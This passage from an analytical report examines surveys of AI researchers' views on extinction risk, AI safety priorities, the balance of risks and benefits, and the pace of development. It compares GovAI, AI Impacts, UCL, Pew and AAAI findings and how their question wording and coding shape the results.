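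These figures also don't show that individual researchers changed their minds. NeurIPS and ICML grew quickly in those years. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 people, while AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 in 2022, after reserving some authors for another team's survey. Many of the 2022 respondents may have been newcomers who had always thought safety mattered.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues tested a change of wording by giving some respondents the old definition and others the same definition with one more example, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no significant difference among 1,329 people, and the combined figure was 70%. This suggests that small edits to the definition matter little, but GovAI had rewritten all of it.

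### Alignment and pre-publication review

In 2019, GovAI also asked researchers how important it is for governments and companies to manage various problems with AI. One of these was value alignment, or making sure that an AI system's goals match human values. Researchers gave it an average of 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly below the 2.55 that the American public had given it in a survey the year before. Both groups thought the problem important. But value alignment is the item closest to the worry about powerful machines that people can't control, and researchers rated it lower than laypeople did, so that worry probably wasn't the main reason 68% of them wanted more safety work.

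GovAI also found that 59% of researchers thought machine learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. This is less than the 68% who wanted safety to have a higher priority, but it may be better evidence of concern. Respondents weren't asked what should get less if safety got more, whereas reviews would take researchers' time and occasionally prevent them from publishing a paper. However, the harms needn't be catastrophic, and a researcher could support reviews because of concerns about surveillance or fraud.

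### Can a 2% risk justify more research?

Some researchers must have wanted safety to have a higher priority even though they gave the worst outcome a probability of 2% or less. Half of the sample gave it 2% or less, and 68% of those who answered the priority question wanted a higher priority for safety. If the people who answered that question were typical of the rest, at least 50 + 68 − 100 = 18% of researchers held both views. The true share was probably a good deal larger, because 18% is the smallest overlap the two figures allow.

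Weighing the chance of a loss by its size is one way to make sense of this combination. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2%, and a research programme would lower it by one hundredth, to 1.98%. With eight billion people alive, that would save an average of 0.0002 × 8 billion, or 1.6 million, lives, not counting people not yet born. If the risk were 0.2%, the same proportional reduction would still save an average of 160,000 lives. Someone who reasons this way can be fairly sure that things will turn out well and still think the field does too little safety research.

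It is unclear how much more they want. GovAI asked about priority relative to 2019, so a respondent who believed almost nobody was working on AI safety could answer "more" and still want it to remain a small specialty.

The calculation also assumes that research would reduce the risk, but a researcher could reasonably doubt that anyone can make a machine safe decades before it exists. In 2016 many apparently did. Grace and colleagues showed respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine with a badly specified goal will push whatever the goal leaves out to extremes, so that people get what they asked for instead of what they want. Of those who responded, 39% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 8% thought it more valuable to work on at the time than other problems, and 63% thought it less valuable. By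 2022, 27% thought it more valuable and 40% less. In 2023, 54% put the problem in the top two categories of importance and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents in general still didn't consider it more valuable to work on.

Another objection is that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any precaution. This objection is serious for risks of one in a billion but weaker at 2%, since people routinely take precautions against much less likely disasters. It still has some force, because a survey answer of 2% is also a guess, and the respondent might have written 0.02% after more thought.

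The other, simpler explanation for the 68% is that GovAI's definition covers ordinary reliability, and people can want AI systems that break less often without believing in any risk of extinction. The answers on Russell's argument make this explanation hard to dismiss. In 2016 nearly half the respondents wanted more safety research, but fewer than one in ten thought alignment was the better thing to work on. Most of that support must have been for something other than alignment research, or for alignment research later.

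Both explanations are probably true of some respondents, but the GovAI data can't show how many fit each one, because a single question about "AI safety" is too broad. *Expert Survey* (2025) had specialists from industry, universities and civil society rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, both for importance and for how easy it would be to make progress. A similar questionnaire, sent to ordinary conference authors, could show whether they want more work on controlling very capable systems or mainly on making software more reliable.

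Writers who argue for research on extinction risk have sometimes cited both kinds of figure together. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on how technical research could lower the chance of human extinction, includes both the 5% median and the 48% who wanted a higher priority for safety research in 2016. Both numbers are accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the 48% wanted more research because of the 5%. The survey results can't show this because there was no question about people's reasons.

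The May 2023 public statement on extinction risk is clearer in this respect because it concerns only extinction. It also ranks the risk, calling for it to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which is a stronger demand than "more than today". It gives no probability, so a researcher whose answer was 2% could consistently sign it. Kestin and Soares cite two polls that used the same sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

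### Since 2019

The GovAI figures are now dated, because the last answers arrived in March 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first showed many researchers how much could be gained from scale. On average, the newly contacted respondents thought there was a 50% chance that HLMI would exist by 2060. Their 2% estimate was about machines that most of them thought were decades away.

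GovAI doesn't seem to have put the same questions to conference authors again. It produced *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), but the answers in that survey represent people who already work on AI risk and policy. The named participants include Allan Dafoe, one of GovAI's co-authors from 2019, and staff of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey of authors from the same six venues that AI Impacts used in 2023, but that survey was about whether AI systems could have experiences of their own. Of those invited, 582 (6.2%) took part.

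The closest thing to a follow-up is therefore the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Besides contacting a new sample, AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them some of GovAI's questions. Their answers could show whether the people behind the 2% and 68% figures later changed their minds, but its published summary doesn't report those answers separately.

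## How many researchers name existential risk as their main worry

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers around the world, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, well behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The survey's first results appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues published the analysis of people's worries in March 2026 and concluded that "only 3%" of AI researchers put existential risks first.

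In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who answered the most quoted question gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The UCL result conflicts with this less than it seems to, partly because of how the UCL team sorted the answers and partly because people can think a disaster fairly likely without it being their main worry.

### Authors from arXiv

No register of AI researchers exists, so the UCL team drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team took 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This pool is broader than a list of authors at leading conferences because it includes scientists from other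 fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20% said it somewhat did.

UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis covers only 4.3% of those invited. Part of the gap arose because the team excluded 1,058 of the 5,318 completed questionnaires, or one in five, where the respondent had not clicked "yes" on the consent form.

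In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, criticises the UCL survey's response rate, comparing its 4% with her own survey's 15%. This overstates the gap because the 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, so the fairer comparison is with UCL's 7.6%. Among people who reached the end, the rates were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. By either measure, AI Impacts' response rate was still at least about twice UCL's, probably in part because it paid respondents and UCL did not.

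Grace also objects that UCL's choice of whom to survey was not transparent. This is hard to maintain because the March 2026 paper gives the categories, the dates and the number of authors. Her complaint about non-response bias is stronger, because O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison between people who answered and people who didn't. They accept that people willing to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

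### From 3,718 answers to about 50 codes

Of the 4,260 people in the analysis, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for answers that didn't address the question and one for answers that didn't fit anywhere else. Each answer could go in up to three categories.

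The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 codes, and at least 18% of answers must have had more than one. Someone who wrote about job losses, surveillance and extinction could therefore count towards the 3.4% for existential risk just as much as someone who wrote only about extinction. About 126 people mentioned existential risk, but fewer may consider it their main worry.

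Sorting the answers also involved judgement, as Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam did most of the coding, and the paper doesn't report how often two people coding the same answer would have agreed. An answer such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" is easy to place, but others are harder. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and more general. That is close to the outcome in the AI Impacts extinction question, but the UCL team used the answer to illustrate a separate code, "disempowerment", which covers any loss of human agency or meaning through automation. The code for existential risk is also broad. The team describes it as fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", which would include disasters that most people survive.

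### Recounting the codes

Karanam's article is subtitled "Our survey suggests not", but Karanam also warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future advanced AI. The published table limits how large that group could be. It lists existential risk at 3.4% and four closely related codes: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%).

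If no answer had more than one of these five codes, together they would cover 12.0% of answers, or about 446 people. If the codes overlapped as much as the limit of three per answer allows, they would cover only 4.0%, or about 149 people. The true figure is probably closer to 12.0%. Four other codes, all about how people use AI, add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them, so overlap reduced that total by about 7%. The same reduction for the five risk codes would leave about 11%. The risk codes may well overlap more, since an answer about an AI system escaping human control could easily receive both the existential risk code and the alignment code.

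Some of these people weren't worried about catastrophe. The sample answer for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which barely expresses a worry. The sample answer for alignment is about high-stakes decisions by systems that may not share our interests, and its author could have been thinking of systems in a bank or a hospital.

Some respondents counted under other codes may also fear a catastrophe. Someone who expects terrorists to use AI to engineer a pandemic, for example, would probably be counted under malicious use. Few of the people who wrote about misuse gave a specific case, according to Karanam, so it is unclear from the answers how many were thinking of something on that scale.

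Even if all five codes count as existential risk, they cover at most 12% of answers, so the finding that most researchers name a different worry still holds. Calling the existential-risk share "only 3%" is harder to justify, because the size of every worry depends on how finely the coder divides the answers. Existential risk ranks sixteenth in the published table, but none of the codes reaches 11%. The next table adds related codes together. O'Donovan and colleagues made the first grouping. The others are illustrations, and someone else might group the codes differently.

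| Theme | Codes added together | Most it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% (nearly 25% after overlap) |
| False or low-quality content | Misinformation, manipulation, slop, indistinguishability | 12.5% |
| Advanced AI and loss of control | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |
| Jobs and skills | Impact on jobs, deskilling | 9.4% |
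| Corporate power | Power concentration, profit-driven development, tech companies | 9.2% |
| Environment | Energy and resources, environment | 2.7% |

When the codes are grouped this way, worries about advanced AI are about as common as worries about false content and much less common than worries about how people use AI. When each code is counted separately, bias gets 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, only slightly more than existential risk. Few people would conclude from those figures that AI researchers don't care about bias or privacy, so the low figure for existential risk may not show a lack of concern either.

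### Second and third worries

A question about people's main worry doesn't measure how many hold a worry as their second or third. The UCL survey also let respondents select several possible harms from a list, and the results were very different. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 77% selected misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. When the same people had to name one thing, 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy.

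If the ratio for existential risk were also nine, the 3.4% who named it would correspond to about 30% who would select it from a list. The real ratio could be much lower, because people who fear extinction may be especially likely to put it first. So the 3.4% is compatible with anything from a tiny group of very worried people to a large minority who have this concern among others.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next 30 years deserved, so they could express many concerns at once. For each scenario, at least a third thought substantial or extreme concern was justified. If each participant could have picked only one scenario, the average share picking each would have been at most about 9%.

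Still, allowing for second and third worries doesn't fully reconcile the two surveys. If the UCL and AI Impacts respondents held the same views, 47% of researchers would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, but at most 12% would name anything in that area as their main worry. At least 35% of researchers, or about three-quarters of those who gave the high probability, would therefore name something else.

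This may be partly because people often worry most about what is close. Many worry more about next month's rent than about their own eventual death. The AI Impacts question had no time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of the distant future. Some people who wrote 10% may also have been guessing in a hurry, and the number may play little part in how they think about AI. If that is common, the AI Impacts figures are weaker evidence of researchers' settled beliefs than their precision suggests. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than human extinction, which partly anticipates the UCL result.

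### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

The UCL team also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI and, as Tech Brew points out, didn't ask when it might arrive, so a researcher could call AGI inevitable but not expect it for two hundred years. The result may therefore be compatible with one from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which found that 76% of the members it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some researchers may expect AGI to come from methods that nobody has invented yet.

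O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5% of people who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in groups of this size. The gap also makes sense, since someone who thinks nobody will ever build AGI has little reason to fear losing control of it. People who didn't think AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2%).

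The 5% and 1% probably each cover only one code. Existential risk and alignment together seem to account for 6 or 7% of all answers, which is more than the figure for either group. If the 5% and 1% covered both codes, the undecided respondents would have to be far more worried than those who thought AGI inevitable, which seems unlikely. The combined share among those who thought AGI inevitable may therefore be higher than 5%, but even if it were 10%, nine in ten of them would have named something else.

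Belief in AGI may not cause the difference. People who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to worry about privacy (5% against 2%), which has no obvious connection with AGI. The two groups probably differ in other ways too, such as what they work on. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that their test shows only that the proportions differ, not why.

All these answers date from June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers' worries may have changed a good deal since then. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports on a survey from the same year. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing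 or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Should surveys ask for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they distrust questions that ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that such questions treat researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future, hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and leave no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They also cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

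Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey had made related objections in Scientific American. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that its questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen, what the AI systems involved could do or when they would exist. He said such vagueness draws attention away from more urgent problems. Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers. He would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit properly.

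Grace (2025) replied to criticisms of this kind in the AI Impacts FAQ on 31 October. She agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false. Second, government officials can't decide whether to rush or regulate a technology without guessing how large its harms and benefits will be. Grace argues that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

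Her first reason is convincing, but it doesn't require probabilities. The UCL survey supports it with an open question, where about 126 people brought up existential risk unprompted. The second reason depends on respondents making different mistakes, so that many of the errors cancel out in the average. If most of them have absorbed the same few arguments and headlines, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and surveying more of them won't help. Grace says the exact numbers matter less than the case they provide for urgent, dedicated analysis, which in practice is close to what Dietterich wants.

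Grace also responds to the criticism that the survey steered people's answers. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Some critics suspect that people write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of a percent. Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels they have to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many others gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as rounding. This is a good argument against the rounding explanation, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote 5% had thought carefully about their answer.

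It also doesn't answer van Erven's objection that the question is vague. Vagueness doesn't seem to have inflated the headline figure, since respondents gave higher probabilities when the question named a cause, loss of human control, than when it was general. But the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one, so this result gives critics another reason to doubt the numbers.

The claim that probability questions hide disagreement is weaker, because AI Impacts publishes the spread of answers as well as the median, and the spread is very wide. The answers to UCL's open question cover a wide variety of topics but don't show how certain respondents were about them.

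### Problems with asking for one worry

The wording of the UCL question also affects the answers. Someone with five serious worries has to leave out four, or ignore the instruction and list several. The word "worries" also combines how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and how often a person thinks about it. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction at 10%. One thinks about it every day and names it, while the other spends every day correcting biased medical data and names bias. Only the first would be counted as naming extinction, although they agree about the risk. A third researcher might put the chance at 0.1% and still name extinction because so many lives are at stake. The share of people who name extinction therefore doesn't show how likely researchers think it is.

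For the same reason, the 3.4% figure gives little support to the UCL paper's advice that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". More than 95% of answers also didn't mention bias, yet O'Donovan and colleagues don't suggest that policymakers should neglect it. There may be good arguments for their advice that don't rely on this figure.

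Another approach is to have people rate each risk separately, as 272 AI experts did for 24 risks in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. The experts judged that, if things carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. An expert could express serious concern about all three, whereas the UCL question would have forced a choice among them.

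Those percentages are estimates of catastrophic risk, not existential risk. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. The experts also had to estimate probabilities, so the UCL authors' doubts about foresight apply to them too. Neither UCL nor AI Impacts asked the same researchers for both a probability of extinction and their main worry. Asking both questions would show how many of those who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more worry most about something else.

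## Risks against benefits, and whether to slow down

Researchers' main worries and the probability they give to a catastrophe don't show what good they expect from AI, so some surveys ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Others ask whether development should go faster or slower. Most researchers say the benefits outweigh the risks, though they may still fear disaster. They are much more divided about how fast development should go.

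### What the 87% contains

In the 2024 UCL survey, 87% of respondents believed that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% believed that the risks outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe researchers as positive about AI on this basis. But the 87% combines two answers that Tech Brew reports separately: 54% saw more benefits than risks, and 33% saw roughly equal amounts of each. It would be equally accurate to add the 33% to the 9% and report that 42% of respondents considered the risks at least as large as the benefits. The fairest short description is that a modest majority thought the benefits were greater.

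The British public was less favourable. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 57% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, and 28% thought the risks were greater. The comparison is rough because the UCL respondents worked in 92 countries. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between those in the UK and the rest.

Researchers seem to view AI more favorably than the public does mainly because they expect more good from it. Fewer than 1% of researchers doubted that AI could do people any good, compared with 36% of the public. When both groups selected harms from a list, they chose the same three most often. Researchers' approval of AI is therefore weak evidence that they expect little harm.

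An overall judgment of AI also leaves out how its benefits and harms are distributed. A large majority of the UCL respondents worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, and that its benefits would be just as uneven.

### High risks together with high benefits

People who call the risks and benefits roughly equal may have very different expectations of AI. One may expect it to change almost nothing, while another expects enormous good and enormous harm. Researchers can tell such people apart only by measuring perceived risks and benefits separately, as Bao, Calice and Brossard did in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists published in October 2025.

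They sorted the respondents with a method called latent profile analysis. Suppose that everyone rates AI's risks and its benefits from 1 to 5, so that each person becomes a point on a chart. The method treats the cloud of points as a mixture of several groups, each scattered around its own typical pair of ratings. The groups are "latent" because nobody observes them directly. A computer adjusts their positions and sizes until the actual answers become as probable as possible, then works out how likely each person is to belong to each group. Someone who rated risks at 4 and benefits at 5 might have an 85% chance of belonging to a group centred on high ratings for both, and a 15% chance of belonging to one that combines low risks with high benefits. The analysts repeat this with different numbers of groups and choose the number that describes the data well without splitting it too finely. (A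 real analysis usually has more than two ratings per person, but works in the same way.)

The analysts named the groups afterwards, so respondents did not call themselves "positive" or "sceptical". O'Donovan and colleagues report these results for the scientists and for a parallel survey of the public.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
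| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. This group was about twice as large as the one with a mainly positive view. Scientists were also about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. They differed from the public more in ambivalence than in positive views, which suggests that working on AI does not simply reassure people.

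If the UCL sample and this one held similar views, 54% of researchers would say that the benefits are greater than the risks, but only about 21% would have a positive profile. At least 33% would therefore see more benefit than risk without being straightforward enthusiasts. Many of them would probably be ambivalent, seeing serious risks but even larger benefits. The exact figure is uncertain because it combines two surveys with response rates of about 8%.

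Bao and colleagues studied AI's social impacts, so a respondent could be ambivalent because of surveillance or unemployment, and the 40.9% doesn't measure how many scientists fear extinction.

### Optimists who allow for extinction

The 2023 AI Impacts survey has better evidence on extinction because it asked the same people about both good and bad outcomes. It asked every participant about the five long-run outcomes of HLMI, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. So about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33) were net optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

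These answers are consistent with each other. A researcher could give 45% to "extremely good", 30% to "on balance good", 10% to "more or less neutral", 10% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad". That researcher would consider good outcomes five times as likely as bad ones, and would probably answer a general question about benefits and risks favourably, but might still think that a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is far too high.

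In other fields, people often judge whether a technology does more good than harm separately from whether its risks are acceptable. Most people think air travel does more good than harm, but few would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Safety regulators commonly limit how likely a deadly failure may be, and a product's usefulness doesn't exempt it from the limit. The Delphi study of 272 experts applied this kind of standard to AI, and MIT Sloan reports that their estimates put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard thresholds of tolerability. The participants came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), so they were a more mixed group than the researchers in the other surveys.

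The comparison with air travel is imperfect because a passenger can usually take the next plane. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an operation with a 5% risk of death. Whether AI is more like the flight or the operation depends on what would happen without it and whether waiting would make it safer, and an overall verdict on AI doesn't answer either question.

### Experts who expect good and want more regulation

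In a survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 people it called AI experts. All of them lived in the United States and had written for or presented at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the group was not limited to machine learning researchers.

Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. 15% of the experts thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them personally, compared with 43% of the public. We can't infer much about views on catastrophe from either result, because an expert may reasonably expect a good salary and better medicine from AI and also fear what it could do to civilisation.

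The two groups almost agreed on regulation. 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. O'Donovan and colleagues highlight this shared desire for more regulation, which the experts held even though they were more optimistic than the public. Since 56% of the experts were optimistic about AI's effect on the country and 56% worried more about too little regulation, at least 12% must have held both views, and the real overlap was probably much larger.

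The UCL respondents approved of AI but also wanted to constrain the companies that make it. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Researchers may hold these views because of concerns about copyright or fairness, so the answers don't measure fear of catastrophe.

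### Faster, slower or neither

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 5% of respondents preferred "much slower" AI progress, 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). The options did not include a complete stop.

A year later, the UCL team asked researchers whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew, about four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, which leaves roughly three in ten who took neither side. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and about 4% gave no clear verdict. Even if everyone in those two groups disagreed with the statement, at least a quarter of all respondents opposed rapid development while judging the benefits equal to or greater than the risks.

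Few of these researchers seem to think about pace often. When they named their main worry, about 60 people (1.6%) wrote about the speed of development. Another 1.0% had the opposite worry, that progress might stall or pause.

O'Donovan and colleagues also report that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These researchers were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though the ones who wanted speed may not be the ones who had these worries. But believing AGI is inevitable could lead to both attitudes, because anyone who takes AGI seriously has more to hope for and more to fear. Some may also reason that if AGI is coming anyway, people they trust should get it first.

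The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its presidential panel's 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these respondents, 77% prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% prioritized the direct pursuit of AGI. The result is weak evidence of caution, since hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Most respondents also doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which makes it easy to rank AGI second. A person could choose the first option and still want useful, limited systems built as fast as possible.

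In the panel's survey, 70% opposed a halt to research aimed at AGI that would last until there is a way to control such systems fully. If this 70% and the 77% who put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of AGI are shares of the same respondents, at least 47% held both views. Some respondents may have understood the proposal as a permanent ban, since engineers can't promise full control even of ordinary software. Others may have opposed a halt but would have accepted a slower pace, an option the question didn't offer.

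### Why a high estimate need not mean slowing down

Two researchers can agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about pace, because the case for slowing down depends on how much a delay would reduce that chance. Suppose both put the risk of extinction at 5%. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay would then cost 6 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than

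6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points.

A researcher should want to slow down if they expect an extra year of safety work to cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%, but not if they think the year would be wasted or that less careful developers would use it to catch up. The starting figure of 5% hardly affects this decision. It would matter only if the risk were so small that a delay could not lower it by 0.075 percentage points.

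The numbers are invented and the calculation is crude. Counting people not yet born would greatly strengthen the case for delay, while a larger medical benefit would weaken it. But the example shows why a survey can find high estimates of risk and no majority for slowing down, even if every respondent has thought the matter through. Conversely, a researcher who considers extinction a fantasy may still want slower progress to give workers, schools or courts time to adapt.

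Interviews gave similar results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI systems that improve AI could make progress much faster. Although most shared this concern, the researchers disagreed about how soon this might happen and what kind of governance would be appropriate. The group was small and selected, so it can't represent the whole field.

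Survey questions about pace have also tended to leave out the option of preparing to slow down later. More than a thousand employees of AI companies took that position in July 2026 by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for tools to control the pace of automated AI development but not for an immediate slowdown. Someone with this view could reasonably have chosen "current speed" in the AI Impacts survey.

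### Changed minds or changed questions

The survey figures on pace seem to show growing caution over time. In 2023, 35% of conference authors preferred slower progress, and in 2024 about 40% of arXiv authors rejected developing AI as quickly as possible. A survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 found a majority for slowing or stopping, which would continue the trend. However, its primary report does not seem to be available, and readers cannot tell from the article who took part or how the wording compares with that of the earlier surveys.

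The rise from 35% to 40% is not good evidence that opinion changed. About 84% of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower, current or only somewhat faster progress, and anyone with those preferences should reject "as quickly as possible" if they take it literally. If opinion had stayed the same and everybody had read the statement literally, about 84% of the UCL respondents would have disagreed with it, but only about 40% did. Either researchers had become far keener on speed within a year or, much more likely, many of them read the statement loosely, perhaps as "as quickly as is safe" or as a general endorsement of progress. People also tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever the subject, and the AI Impacts question had no statement to agree with.

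How a survey treats people in the middle can matter even more. Suppose the same researchers as in 2023 were surveyed again, with their views unchanged, but could answer only "slower" or "faster". The 27% who were content with the current speed would have to choose. If six in ten of them chose "slower", they would add about 16 points to the existing 35%, giving a 51% majority for slowing down. If only four in ten did, the total would be 46%, and the headline would be that most AI researchers want to speed up.

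Survey results on AI's risks and benefits vary just as much. Timing can't explain most of the variation, because UCL and Pew both collected their answers in the second half of 2024 or just before it. The share of researchers or experts with a favourable view was 54%, 56% or 87%, depending on the question and how the analyst adds up the answers.

Some researchers have probably changed their minds since 2024, given how much AI systems have improved. To find out how many, someone would have to ask the people who answered the 2023 question about pace to answer it again, as GovAI did in 2019 with the question about long-run outcomes. That would be a much better test than comparing conference authors with arXiv authors, and a few hundred replies would be enough to detect a shift of ten points.

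## Subfield and familiarity with safety arguments

Researchers in different parts of AI have seldom answered the same question about catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether concern depends on what a person works on. In 2022, 36% of language researchers found a catastrophe plausible, but nobody seems to have asked roboticists, for example, the same question. The clearest contrast is between AI researchers in general and specialists in AI risk, many of whom give far higher probabilities. The specialists may know more about the danger, or worried people may be more likely to become specialists.

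### Four groups and one question

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Müller sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of bold claims about progress. The second group had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on AGI and its risks, and most of them did technical work. The third group consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers, and the fourth consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

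Respondents assumed that HLMI, here a machine that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person, would eventually exist. They then answered an early version of the five-outcome question that AI Impacts and GovAI later used. In this version, the worst outcome was labelled "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Extremely good (mean) | Existential catastrophe (mean) | Even chance of HLMI by (median) |
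|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 28% | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 31% | 6% | 2050 |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 20% | 8% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 24% | 18% | 2040 |

The 18% average for all respondents depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers, and the average would have been 14% if each group had counted equally. The Greek researchers and the highly cited authors together averaged about 7%.

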